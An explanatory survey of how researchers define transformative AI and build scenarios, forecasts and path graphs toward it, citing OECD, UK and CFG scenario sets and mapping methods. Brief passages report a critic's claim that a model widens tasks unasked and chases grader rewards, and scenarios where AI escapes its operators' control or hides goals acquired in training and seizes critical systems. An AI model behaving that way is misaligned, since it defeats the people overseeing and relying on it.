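# Scenarios for the development of transformative AI, and how to trace the paths that lead to them from present systems

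## What is transformative AI, and where do present systems stand?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition depends only on the effect, so it leaves open how such an AI would work and how closely it would resemble a human mind. As of late 2026, AI has not had an effect that large. Researchers and planners are trying to work out how development could lead from today's commercial systems to transformative AI, because preparation takes years and the right preparation depends on the path.

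The term goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Holden Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was deciding how much of its effort to put into AI. He asked which developments in history had mattered most, settled on the two revolutions, and roughly defined transformative AI as AI that precipitates a comparable or larger transition. Since that leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed version. An AI counts under it if it meets at least one of three descriptions:

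- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the driving technology, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky conceded that neither version strictly implies the other. In a separate note, Open Philanthropy stressed that it had in mind a far bigger change than people usually mean by "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution".

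### Three levels of transformation

Many people mean something smaller when they call AI transformative. By 2018, consultants, think tanks and the White House were all describing AI as already transforming business or daily life. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) tried to sort out these uses. It argues that every transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. That condition alone excludes little, since the paper's own examples of technologies that society cannot easily abandon include the QWERTY keyboard. The paper therefore uses two further dimensions, breadth (how many areas of life change) and extremity (how large the change is), to distinguish three levels of transformative change.

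Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. The authors thought that AI that already existed, such as drone swarms and automated surveillance, might do this if it spread widely enough.

Transformative AI, in one sense of the term, could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. One sign of this would be a general rise in productivity. Two proposed candidates were practical conversation with machines, made possible by ever larger language models, and automated decision-making that learns from recorded data.

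Radically transformative AI would change measures of human progress, such as economic output or health, as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Examples would include systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks and systems that automate enough of science to speed it up dramatically.

Karnofsky's term therefore corresponds to the top level, even though the middle level has that name. This mismatch causes confusion. Convergence Analysis, a research group that builds AI scenarios, uses the two revolutions as a loose benchmark but defines transformative AI as AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society, a standard that electricity would meet. Comparing two claims about transformative AI therefore requires first checking which level each one concerns.

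The levels need not arrive in order. Steam power began as one useful technology and eventually led to the industrial revolution, while nuclear weapons transformed war but did not directly lead to broader change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone left open whether smaller transformations would give warning before AI caused radical change. They also pointed out that no single invention is known to have produced a change of the largest kind. Such changes came from clusters of technologies, and AI may be more a method for producing such a cluster than a single technology.

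### How it differs from human-level AI

Human-level AI is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. It goes by several names, whose definitions differ in strictness. One common definition of high-level machine intelligence is AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) sometimes means AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, and sometimes only AI that can perform "most economically valuable work", the phrase in OpenAI's charter. These terms all describe what a system can do, whereas "transformative AI" describes its effect on the world.

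Karnofsky expected that human-level AI would probably be transformative, but he thought AI could also be transformative without being human-level. A system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments could accelerate technology enormously while lacking many ordinary human abilities. Convergence Analysis gives another example, a totalitarian state that uses AI to defeat its rivals and make its rule extremely stable. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledged, however, that some people may question whether even human-level AI could match the industrial revolution on its own.

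### Scenarios, forecasts and paths

A scenario is a consistent account of how the future could unfold, with or without a probability. In one scenario, specialised AI makes energy cheap, which leads to an end of poverty. A forecast is a checkable claim about the future with a probability or a date. In 2016, for example, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. A path is a sequence of steps from present systems to a stated end state. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone sketched one in which developers join language interfaces to powerful decision-making systems, people and machines together improve the result over many rounds, and the resulting systems collectively replace most current jobs.

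A plausible path to transformative AI is easy to mistake for a probable one. A path is plausible if nothing known rules it out and each step could bring about the next. It is probable only if it is likely to happen, and every added step lowers that likelihood. If a path has five steps, each with an 80% chance once the one before it has happened, the chance of the whole path is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The path is therefore more likely than not to fail, even though each step is likely to follow from the last.

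*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, argues that governments should treat forecasts of AGI the way defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. Planners prepare for such a war without first agreeing on its odds, because they pick contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding. This is good advice on what to prepare for, but it helps less with how much to spend on each contingency, since that depends on the odds.

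### Capability, deployment, transformation

Much disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive comes from people forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: capability, deployment and transformation. At the capability stage, a system with the relevant ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when companies have built that capability into widely used products and ways of working. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics become measurable at a significant scale. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models drafted most of their text, which human researchers directed and checked.

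In their example, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both can be right, because the first prediction is about a capability and the second is about a transformation, which may well come fifteen years later. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A similar gap appears in a survey of AI researchers, whose median dates were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour, although the wording of the questions may explain part of the difference.

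Electricity may not be a good guide to how AI will spread. A factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild the shop floor, while a software company can offer a new model to everyone with an internet connection on the day of release. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sufficiently capable systems might even help with their own deployment. Convergence Analysis argues that if transformative AI takes the form of agents that pursue their own goals, "adoption" is the wrong way to think about its spread. The stages also don't settle every dispute. RAND notes that people in the same organisation, with the same definitions and data, still reach very different conclusions.

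The stages also show that the original definition is ambiguous. Nobody can confirm that an AI has precipitated a transition until the transition is under way, so Karnofsky's rough version belongs to the stage of transformation. His detailed version depends mostly on what systems can do, and a system could meet it inside one laboratory. He based his 10% estimate on the detailed version, so what he forecast could happen by 2036 in an economy that still looked much as it does now.

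### The 2020 Delphi study

The question of which scenarios and paths lead to transformative AI first appeared in the research literature as an explicit agenda item in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020). The study used the Delphi technique, which originated at RAND, to ask experts what researchers who forecast AI should work on. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, then answer again after the organisers give them an anonymous summary of the group's views.

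The organisers invited 32 people with experience in economics, technological forecasting or work on the future of AI, and 15 took part: five from universities, four from industry, four from nonprofits and two from governments. In the first round, participants answered four open-ended prompts, including one about which questions forecasters should prioritise. The organisers merged duplicate questions, grouped related ones and circulated the result for anonymous comment. Then 12 of the 15 participants rated the questions from 1 to 5 for both importance and feasibility. One group of four questions concerned scenarios.

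| Question | Mean importance | Mean feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| What are the most probable development scenarios? | 4.11 | 2.86 |
| How can researchers identify the most plausible paths to various transformative AI technologies? | 4.20 | 2.83 |
| What new applications and services will new AI technologies make possible? | 3.41 | 2.49 |
| What effect does natural language processing (AI that handles human language) have on AI capabilities? | 3.34 | 3.21 |
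| *Average over all questions in the study* | 3.83 | 3.35 |

The experts thus placed probable scenarios and plausible paths among the ten or so most important questions in the study, and thought both were harder than average to answer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues read this as tentative agreement that scenario analysis is "important yet challenging". But when the same experts rated methods, they gave scenario analysis 4.08 for feasibility. Apparently they thought it was easy enough to run a scenario exercise, but hard to find out which scenarios are likely.

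These numbers are weak evidence. Participants could skip items, and only nine rated each of the scenario questions. Individual scores typically varied by about a point around the mean, so each mean is uncertain by roughly a third of a point. The order of the top two questions is therefore not meaningful, and their lead over the other two is suggestive at best. The discussion phase drew two minor comments, and the experts rated everything only once, so none of them revised a score after seeing the others'. General questions also tended to score higher than specific ones throughout the study, which may have lowered the scores for applications and language. The low score for language looks mistaken now anyway, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are language models.

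### The starting point in late 2026

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, then usually trained further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the latest releases: Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic on 9 November, three Gemini 4 models from Google between 10 and 18 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol from OpenAI on 17 November. No company is far ahead. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* reports scores of 61 for Google's mid-priced model, 59 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6.2 Sol.

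AI deployment is well under way but uneven. *The demand for frontier intelligence*, OpenAI's December study of its own business customers, found that weekly requests per active user rose 3.5-fold for its large reasoning models between 20 April and 22 November, against 1.4-fold for all requests. Engineering and IT staff used these models more than sales or administrative staff did. Use tended to grow faster in departments where the models had improved most at the kind of work done there, but the correlation was only 0.34, so capability gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth. The request counts are not evidence that output rose.

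The strongest systems do well on difficult problems with a clear answer and on computer tasks. Anthropic reports that its own model, Fable 5.2, scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating ordinary software, and 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The strongest systems can also complete some long tasks. As early as December 2025, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours.

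Present systems are unreliable at working out what a person wants. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges the request, widens the task without being asked and pursues what an automated grader would reward. This is one critic's view, but he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the launch that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". Strength in one field also does not carry over to the next. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on AutomationBench and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, far below the scores for operating software.

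Present systems mostly cannot yet do demanding professional work from start to finish. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of such work in eleven valuable fields, including chip design, law, biology and AI research. The best model at its launch in early November scored 12%. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models on its 206 tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, but they judged it bad at software engineering. The benchmark was designed to be hard, so the 12% score is not an estimate of the share of professional work that AI can do. Performance at this level is still far from Karnofsky's threshold of performing, unaided and at a competitive cost, the tasks that make up most of the world's jobs, many of which are not done at a computer.

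## How is a set of scenarios drawn up?

AI could develop from the systems of late 2026 in more ways than anyone could describe, so planners work with a small set of scenarios. To draw up the set, they first choose what should differ between the scenarios, such as the speed of progress or the number of leading developers. They then decide how widely each could vary by a given year, pick a few combinations and write a story for each. A single narrative, such as *AI 2027*, instead follows one imagined timeline in detail.

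### Levels of progress

In the simplest sets, the scenarios differ only in how fast AI improves. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) drew up one such set for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They reviewed research, interviewed experts and extended past trends, using information available up to October 2025, and arrived at four scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What people still provide |
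|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does various tasks that take people hours, but makes too many errors to be reliable | Detailed prompts, context and review |
| Progress slows | Does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, and assists with computer and web tasks | Clearly defined tasks, guidance, and review of important decisions |
| Progress continues | Does many professional digital tasks that might take a person a month | General direction and limits |
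| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, and revises its own broad goals when circumstances change | Collaboration where necessary |

Progress stalls if current machine-learning methods hit fundamental limits and nobody finds an innovation as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It slows if these methods mature and researchers have already made the easiest improvements.

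Progress can continue only if developers keep finding more compute and data, and if these keep producing better systems. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, but they note that investors will pay for such runs only if the returns justify it. They are also unsure whether training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, improves other kinds of reasoning. Progress could accelerate if researchers find much better algorithms, or if AI systems take over much of AI research.

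Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on this work for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide. In their summary, they combine the two slower scenarios and name shortages of data or energy as possible causes. They consider all the outcomes plausible, from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration.

A single scale is easy to understand, but it can't show that abilities may improve at different rates. Hobbs and colleagues therefore score nine abilities separately, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 is human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. Each scenario also has two variants, which for continued progress are "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI". The scenarios describe only capability, so a planner who wants to consider who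 controls the systems, how widely people use them or whether they are safe has to add that separately.

### Two axes

A planner can make the two uncertainties they care most about the axes of a grid and write one scenario for each quadrant. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) uses the advance of AI and the readiness of the workforce as its axes. In its Supercharged Progress scenario, AI advances exponentially and workers are widely prepared for it.

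The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also presents its scenarios on two axes. The first, speed, separates scenarios in which automated AI research leads quickly to autonomous, general-purpose agents from those in which progress levels off and companies build narrower products. The second, concentration, separates scenarios in which one actor dominates advanced AI from those in which several compete. CFG's *The future of AI* contains five scenarios, each with two endings.

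- **Plateau:** AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. It ends either with cheap AI that people widely use and accept, or with a wave of automated hacking.
- **Big AI:** A few companies dominate the market with capable agents. Digital workers drive economic growth in one ending, while in the other the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge.
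- **Diplomacy:** A major AI incident slows development. Afterwards, progress either continues under tight control or speeds up again as competition returns.
- **Arms Race:** The American and Chinese governments back rival projects. This leads either to war or to a long standoff between blocs.
- **Take-off:** Automated research produces AI far beyond human ability. CFG revised one ending to include competing developers in many places after Chinese companies released strong models.

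The two endings of Plateau show how a pair of axes can leave out important variables. Both endings start in the same gradual, decentralised world and depend on the result of one enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investment collapses, but people keep using the AI they have. If it succeeds, a rival publishes a similar model for anyone to download, a research group removes its safeguards, and criminals use it to attack poorly protected organisations. Whether the decade is quiet or chaotic therefore depends partly on open release and the strength of safeguards, neither of which is on an axis.

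CFG acknowledges that it did not define the axes precisely and placed the scenarios only approximately. The axes help readers navigate the set, but CFG built the scenarios from nine variables.

### Critical uncertainties

Planners can avoid the limits of two axes by using more variables. In futures work, a critical uncertainty is a factor that could strongly affect the outcome and whose course is hard to foresee. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses six, each with a scale from 1 to 5:

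- **Capability:** how far AI improves, from slow progress to systems that outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.
- **Distribution:** how widely companies and countries share access to the best AI, from a near-monopoly to open competition.
- **Security:** how well people can control AI and limit its misuse.
- **Adoption:** how deeply people and businesses build AI into their activities, and how much autonomy they give it.
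- **Job displacement:** whether AI mainly helps workers or mainly replaces them.
- **Cooperation:** whether countries agree on shared standards or fall into conflict.

The ends of each scale mark the plausible range for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. The authors combined the scales using research and expert judgement, then tested the results in workshops and peer review.

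| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, shortages of compute and specialised data slow progress after 2028. AI writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended tasks, so job losses fall mostly on junior staff in a few sectors. A fall in the value of AI companies holds back the economy for a time.

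In the Open Frontier scenario, AI has the same level of capability, but open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with the best private ones. Businesses and attackers both benefit from cheap AI. Chinese systems become standard outside the United States and Europe, and some AI systems escape their operators' control.

In Augmented Growth, AI can do most tasks a remote worker could do, but laws, social attitudes and limited compute keep people involved in most work. Unemployment stays stable, and wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s.

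In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI is equally capable, but two American companies control the leading systems and employers use them to replace staff. British unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones.

In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task, and automated research produces decades of scientific advances within years. The United States and China compete for the lead, while the best AI hides goals it acquired in training and gains control of critical systems.

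The extra variables matter most in the comparison between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. The two scenarios would be close together on a grid of capability and adoption, but most workers gain in the first and a great many lose their jobs in the second. The main difference is whether AI helps workers or replaces them, which a two-axis chart would probably have left out.

#### Gaps in the set

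Six scales with five values each allow 15,625 combinations, so any five scenarios leave large gaps. For example, no scenario combines very capable AI with slow adoption, since adoption scores at least 4 wherever capability scores 3 or more. The Government Office for Science concedes that restricted access, law or culture could hold adoption back even if AI becomes very capable. This gap matters because AI may become very capable many years before it has transformative effects.

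The set also has no scenario in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and stays under control. If a policy fails in Take-Off, the test therefore cannot show whether it would also fail if equally capable AI stayed under control.

The capability levels are also less firmly tied to past trends than their names suggest. At the middle level, where progress has "continued", the office describes AI that can do tasks that take a person a month or longer. It cites an estimate from METR that by February 2026 the best models could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time, and a doubling time of about seven months for task length. Extending that trend to the end of 2030 gives roughly 3,700 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, so progress could slow considerably and still fit the description. The office explains that METR's data cover structured tasks better than messy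 ones, and that it did not build the scenarios from a single benchmark. That is sensible, but it means that readers have to judge for themselves what counts as "continued" progress.

Most of the set also falls short of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, and only Take-Off clearly comes close by 2030. In Augmented Growth, the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year, which is healthy growth but not a new industrial revolution. In Transformation Economy, lost wages and weaker consumer spending cancel almost all of the growth that AI would have brought to Britain.

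### Morphological analysis

With more than a few variables, planners need a systematic way to search the combinations. Ten variables with five values each give 9,765,625 combinations. Morphological analysis shortens the work by checking values in pairs. The analyst lists the possible values of every variable, looks for pairs that contradict each other, and rules out every combination that contains such a pair. In the ten-variable case, there are only 1,125 pairs to check.

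A small example has four variables with three values each:

- **Progress:** slow, steady or fast.
- **Leading developers:** one, a few or many.
- **Adoption:** few firms, about half of firms, or nearly all.
- **Office jobs:** little change, losses in some occupations, or AI replaces most workers.

These give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. AI cannot replace most office workers if few firms use it, so the analyst rules out that pair. The pair appears in 9 combinations, because the other two variables can be combined in 3 × 3 ways, so removing it leaves 72. Suppose the analyst also decides that slow progress could not lead to AI that replaces most office workers. That pair also appears in 9 combinations, but the first rule has already removed the 3 in which few firms use AI, so the second rule removes only 6 more and leaves 66.

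Sixty-six scenarios are still far too many to write up, so someone has to choose among them or group them. For its earlier set, drawn up in 2023, the Government Office for Science began with five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Testing each outcome against the others reduced these to 13. Experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative, which were not necessarily the most likely.

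CFG began with 25 factors and cut them to nine. It dropped factors that were mainly causes or effects of others, such as job losses, which depend largely on what AI agents can do. It then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast, and another is whether at least 20 countries and regions have agreed binding limits on AI development. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers.

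CFG describes four kinds of combination that it excluded:

- An arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because governments would probably not make AI a security priority without rapid gains.
- A world with neither automated research nor a reliable way to align very capable AI, which means making it share its developer's goals.
- Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.
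- A developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors, together with an American lead over China of less than a year, unless an international agreement exists.

These exclusions would leave 210 of the 512 possible combinations. CFG grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories through internal discussion, then revised them after feedback from 20 outside experts. Most of the narrowing therefore came from judgement about which differences mattered. Planners can also have experts rate the combinations and use software to sort them into clusters. This makes the grouping easier to repeat, but the result still depends on which experts give the ratings.

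CFG excluded several scenarios that are logically possible, though this may be reasonable for a policy exercise. It considers powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse plausible, but left them out because misuse matters more to policymakers. It also excluded a world without automated research or reliable alignment, which is roughly the world of 2025, on the grounds that misalignment is less dangerous when AI is less capable. The rule about a leading developer holds only if that developer is American. If a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, the American lead would be less than a year.

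### Which scenario will readers believe?

Scenario writers usually insist that their scenarios are not forecasts, but readers often look for a forecast anyway. Planners commonly worry that readers given low, medium and high scenarios will choose the middle one, whatever the evidence for it. In the British set, that could favour Augmented Growth. It is third of five, it has the middle level of capability, and the Government Office for Science added it partly to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It is also the most pleasant of the five. An official who treats it as the default would plan for stable employment and good international cooperation without any evidence that these are likely.

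With an even number of scenarios, none is exactly in the middle, but one can still sound like the default. Of the OECD's four, "progress continues" does, because it requires nothing to change.

Precise numbers can mislead in the same way. CFG estimated how fast the largest training runs would grow in each scenario, starting at 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. It chose these rates to match the stories and presents them as an aid to comparison, so they are not independent evidence that any of the stories will come true.

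### The case for leaving out probabilities

The OECD, British and CFG sets don't assign probabilities to their scenarios, for different reasons. Hobbs and colleagues found that the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict progress to 2030. The Government Office for Science argues that AI involves deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that calculating probabilities cannot resolve it. CFG considered adding likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each scenario seriously and study the decisions that could lead to it.

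Detailed stories are the wrong things to assign probabilities to. The British scenarios overlap, and the office expects the real future to mix elements of several, so their probabilities would not add up to 100%. Each story also contains so many details that the chance of all of them coming true is close to zero. These are better reasons to leave out probabilities than low confidence, which people can express by spreading the probabilities widely. The OECD's four levels of progress are easier to assign probabilities to, because they cover nearly the whole range and hardly overlap.

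Scenarios without numerical probabilities also involve judgements of likelihood. The Government Office for Science writes that the market for the most advanced AI is "expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030". In its Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, so the office evidently considers that part of the scenario unlikely. The British health department made a similar judgement when it adapted the set. It took highly capable AI as given and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, so it did not test its plans against a slowdown.

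Scenarios are usually defended as a way to test plans. Officials imagine how a policy would fare in each scenario and change it where it fails. They can also start from a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, or act out a scenario in a role-playing exercise. These uses don't require agreement on how likely each scenario is.

Officials can choose a policy without knowing which scenario is likely if it does at least as well as every alternative in all the scenarios, and better in some. Testing policies against the scenarios can also expose a hidden assumption, or show that a cheap precaution would prevent a disaster. But these benefits depend on how wide a range of futures the scenarios cover. A policy that works in all five British scenarios could still fail if AI becomes very capable but businesses adopt it slowly.

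The defence is not enough when the best choice differs between scenarios. Suppose Plan A would leave a government £10 million better off than Plan B if AI progress slows, but £30 million worse off if it takes off. If these are the only two outcomes, Plan A has the better expected result only if the chance of a take-off is below 25%, the point at which the expected gain and loss are equal (10 × 0.75 = 30 × 0.25). The government therefore has to judge whether the chance is above or below 25%, but it doesn't need an exact probability.

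## How are the steps from present systems to transformative AI mapped?

A scenario describes one possible future, and even a good set of scenarios covers only a handful. To study the steps between present systems and transformative AI, researchers draw a graph. Each point, or node, stands for a development such as a new capability, and each arrow shows that one development leads to another. A graph can hold many paths at once, so a planner can see which steps several paths share and whether every path depends on a single advance.

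An arrow from one step to another can mean that the first is necessary for the second or only that it makes the second easier, so two experts could draw the same arrow and expect different futures. Suppose an arrow runs from "AI agents reliably complete month-long projects" to "AI agents do most AI research". If the first step is necessary, the second cannot happen without it. If the first only makes the second easier, agents might come to do most AI research anyway, perhaps by splitting the work into short tasks.

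### The roadmap that failed

The first systematic attempt to map the way to human-level AI (HLAI) was a workshop in 2009. Thirteen experts who worked mainly on HLAI tried to agree on a series of milestones between the AI of the time and HLAI. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) reports that they agreed on very little, and that each tended to recommend the route that fitted their own research. The organisers concluded that reaching HLAI was like climbing a mountain with many routes to the top, where it is hard to tell which is easiest.

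The workshop produced a chart of seven test situations, arranged by the level of mental development each requires. They included learning to play any video game, understanding a story and learning what a schoolchild learns. The hardest was the Nilsson test, in which a machine has to do the jobs people do for a living. The chart had no arrows, so it didn't show which ability would lead to which.

By 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought that advances in video games and language had arguably covered more than half of the chart. They warned that it would be extreme to read this as a realistic measure of progress towards human-level AI. The warning still applies, because a system can complete most of the chart and still be far from passing the Nilsson test. Language models now handle reading comprehension and much of what schools teach, but they still struggle with demanding professional work,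 as the GDPx results show.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed trying again with methods that draw networks. They wrote that the best evidence for these methods was the failure of the 2009 roadmap. This is weak evidence because the failure of one method does not show that another will succeed. They also acknowledged that planners usually apply network methods to the economic and social forces around a technology, and rarely to its technical parts.

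### Four ways to draw the network

Ross Gruetzemacher, who also led the 2020 Delphi study, compares three existing methods with one of his own in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

| Method | Number of scenarios | Produces numbers? | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario network mapping | 30 to 50 | No | Handles complex cases with many scenarios | Takes a lot of time and 15 to 20 experts |
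| Cognitive maps | 8 to 24 | No | Quick to make, and useful when several organisations are involved | Lacks rigour and develops scenarios poorly |
| Fuzzy cognitive maps | 8 to 18 | Yes | Flexible, and can combine several people's maps | The numbers have limited value |
| Judgmental distillation mapping | 6 to 30 | Yes | Gives probabilities for complex cases | Needs many resources and a wide range of experts |

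#### Scenario network mapping

In scenario network mapping, a "scenario" is a small piece of a path, such as the invention of a new training method, rather than a complete account of the future. Dennis List, who developed the technique, found that four half-day workshops with about 20 people worked best. The participants think of several hundred possible developments, reduce them to the 30 to 50 most plausible, and connect these with arrows. They can add, move or remove scenarios as new information arrives.

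Participants can also split any scenario into smaller ones. "AI agents automate AI research", for example, could become separate scenarios for forming hypotheses, running experiments and judging the results, each with its own prerequisites. This is the main reason Gruetzemacher and Paradice preferred the technique for human-level AI, whose components nobody fully knows. The finished map shows which paths the group considers possible, but not how likely they are or how long they would take.

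#### Cognitive maps

A cognitive map shows what one person or group believes about cause and effect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod introduced such maps to social science in the 1970s to represent decision-makers' beliefs. Experts can draw one quickly, and comparing two experts' maps shows where they disagree. However, an arrow on the map is evidence only of a belief, which may be wrong.

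In a fuzzy cognitive map, each node represents a development and has a value between 0 and 1. Each arrow has a weight, which is negative if one development holds another back. The analyst updates the map in rounds. In a simple version, the analyst multiplies each node's value by the weight of each arrow that leaves it, adds the result to the node at the other end, and then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

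Suppose a map has three nodes: investment in AI, AI capability and public opposition. Investment raises capability (+0.4), capability raises opposition (+0.5), and opposition reduces investment (−0.6). With made-up starting values, the nodes change as follows.

| Round | Investment | Capability | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
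| 3 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.88 | 1 |

After the fourth round nothing changes. Opposition is at its maximum, investment has stopped, and capability no longer improves. But suppose the experts forgot that better AI attracts investors. Adding an arrow from capability to investment with a weight of +0.7 makes investment rise to its maximum and stay there, even though opposition is just as strong.

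This kind of map is useful for finding which feedback loops matter, but less useful for forecasting, because its values have no natural unit. An investment of 0.26 does not represent a sum of money or a probability, and a round does not correspond to a year.

#### Judgmental distillation mapping

Gruetzemacher designed judgmental distillation mapping to produce probabilities and dates. A forecasting team gathers historical data, statistical trends, expert forecasts and scenarios, some of which may come from an earlier mapping workshop. The team breaks this material into manageable pieces, asks experts about them in interviews and questionnaires, and combines the answers into a single map of future technologies.

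Experts directly forecast only the technologies closest to the present, giving a probability for each possible date. For later technologies, they judge which earlier ones lead to them. A computer then runs thousands of simulations. In each one, it picks a random date for each early technology, weighted by the experts' probabilities, and works out when the later ones would follow.

Suppose in one run technology X arrives in 2029 and technology Y in 2033, and technology Z takes two years to develop once its prerequisites exist. If Z needs both X and Y, it arrives in 2035. If either is enough, it arrives in 2031. The share of all runs in which Z arrives by 2035 is the estimated probability that it will exist by then.

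The method is expensive because it needs professional forecasters as well as many AI experts. The forecasters' own judgement also affects the result, since they decide what to ask and how to combine the answers. Gruetzemacher suggested repeating the process about once a year, perhaps at a workshop attached to an annual conference.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher (2020) developed and tried out two new mapping methods. The Delphi study of research questions came from the same project. He found that mapping suits transformative AI because a graph can include many possible technologies, but that forecasters also need expert judgement and statistics. The trials could show that people are able to use the methods, but not that the maps were accurate, because in 2020 it was too early to know whether the developments on them would happen.

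### Calculating a probability from a graph

A simple graph needs no computer. Suppose the target, C, requires milestone A and also either B or D. For illustration, C could be transformative AI, A could be agents that reliably complete month-long projects, B could be agents that run scientific research on their own, and D could be agents cheap enough to replace most office workers. Suppose also that:

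- A has a 70% chance of happening.
- If A happens, B has a 50% chance.
- If A happens, D has a 30% chance.

If B and D are independent once A has happened, the chance that neither follows is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The chance that at least one follows is therefore 0.65, and the chance of reaching C is 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455, or about 46%.

A forecaster who considered only the route through B would get 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Considering only one path can therefore make an outcome look too unlikely, because other paths can also lead to it.

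But B and D are probably not independent. A shortage of chips could prevent both, for example. If D only happens when B does, it adds nothing to the chance of reaching C, which is 0.35. If B and D never happen together, their chances add up to 0.8, and the chance of reaching C is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. So experts could agree on the graph and on all three figures, yet put the chance of transformative AI anywhere from 35% to 56%. To narrow this range, they would have to estimate how likely B is if D happens.

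The graph also shows that A is the milestone most worth watching. In the independent case, the chance of reaching C rises from 46% to 65% if A happens and falls to zero if A proves impossible. If D proves impossible, the chance falls only to 35%, because the route through B remains.

### Early warning milestones

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) turned this idea into a three-step method for giving governments and the public advance notice of major changes. They call their warning signs "canaries", after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air.

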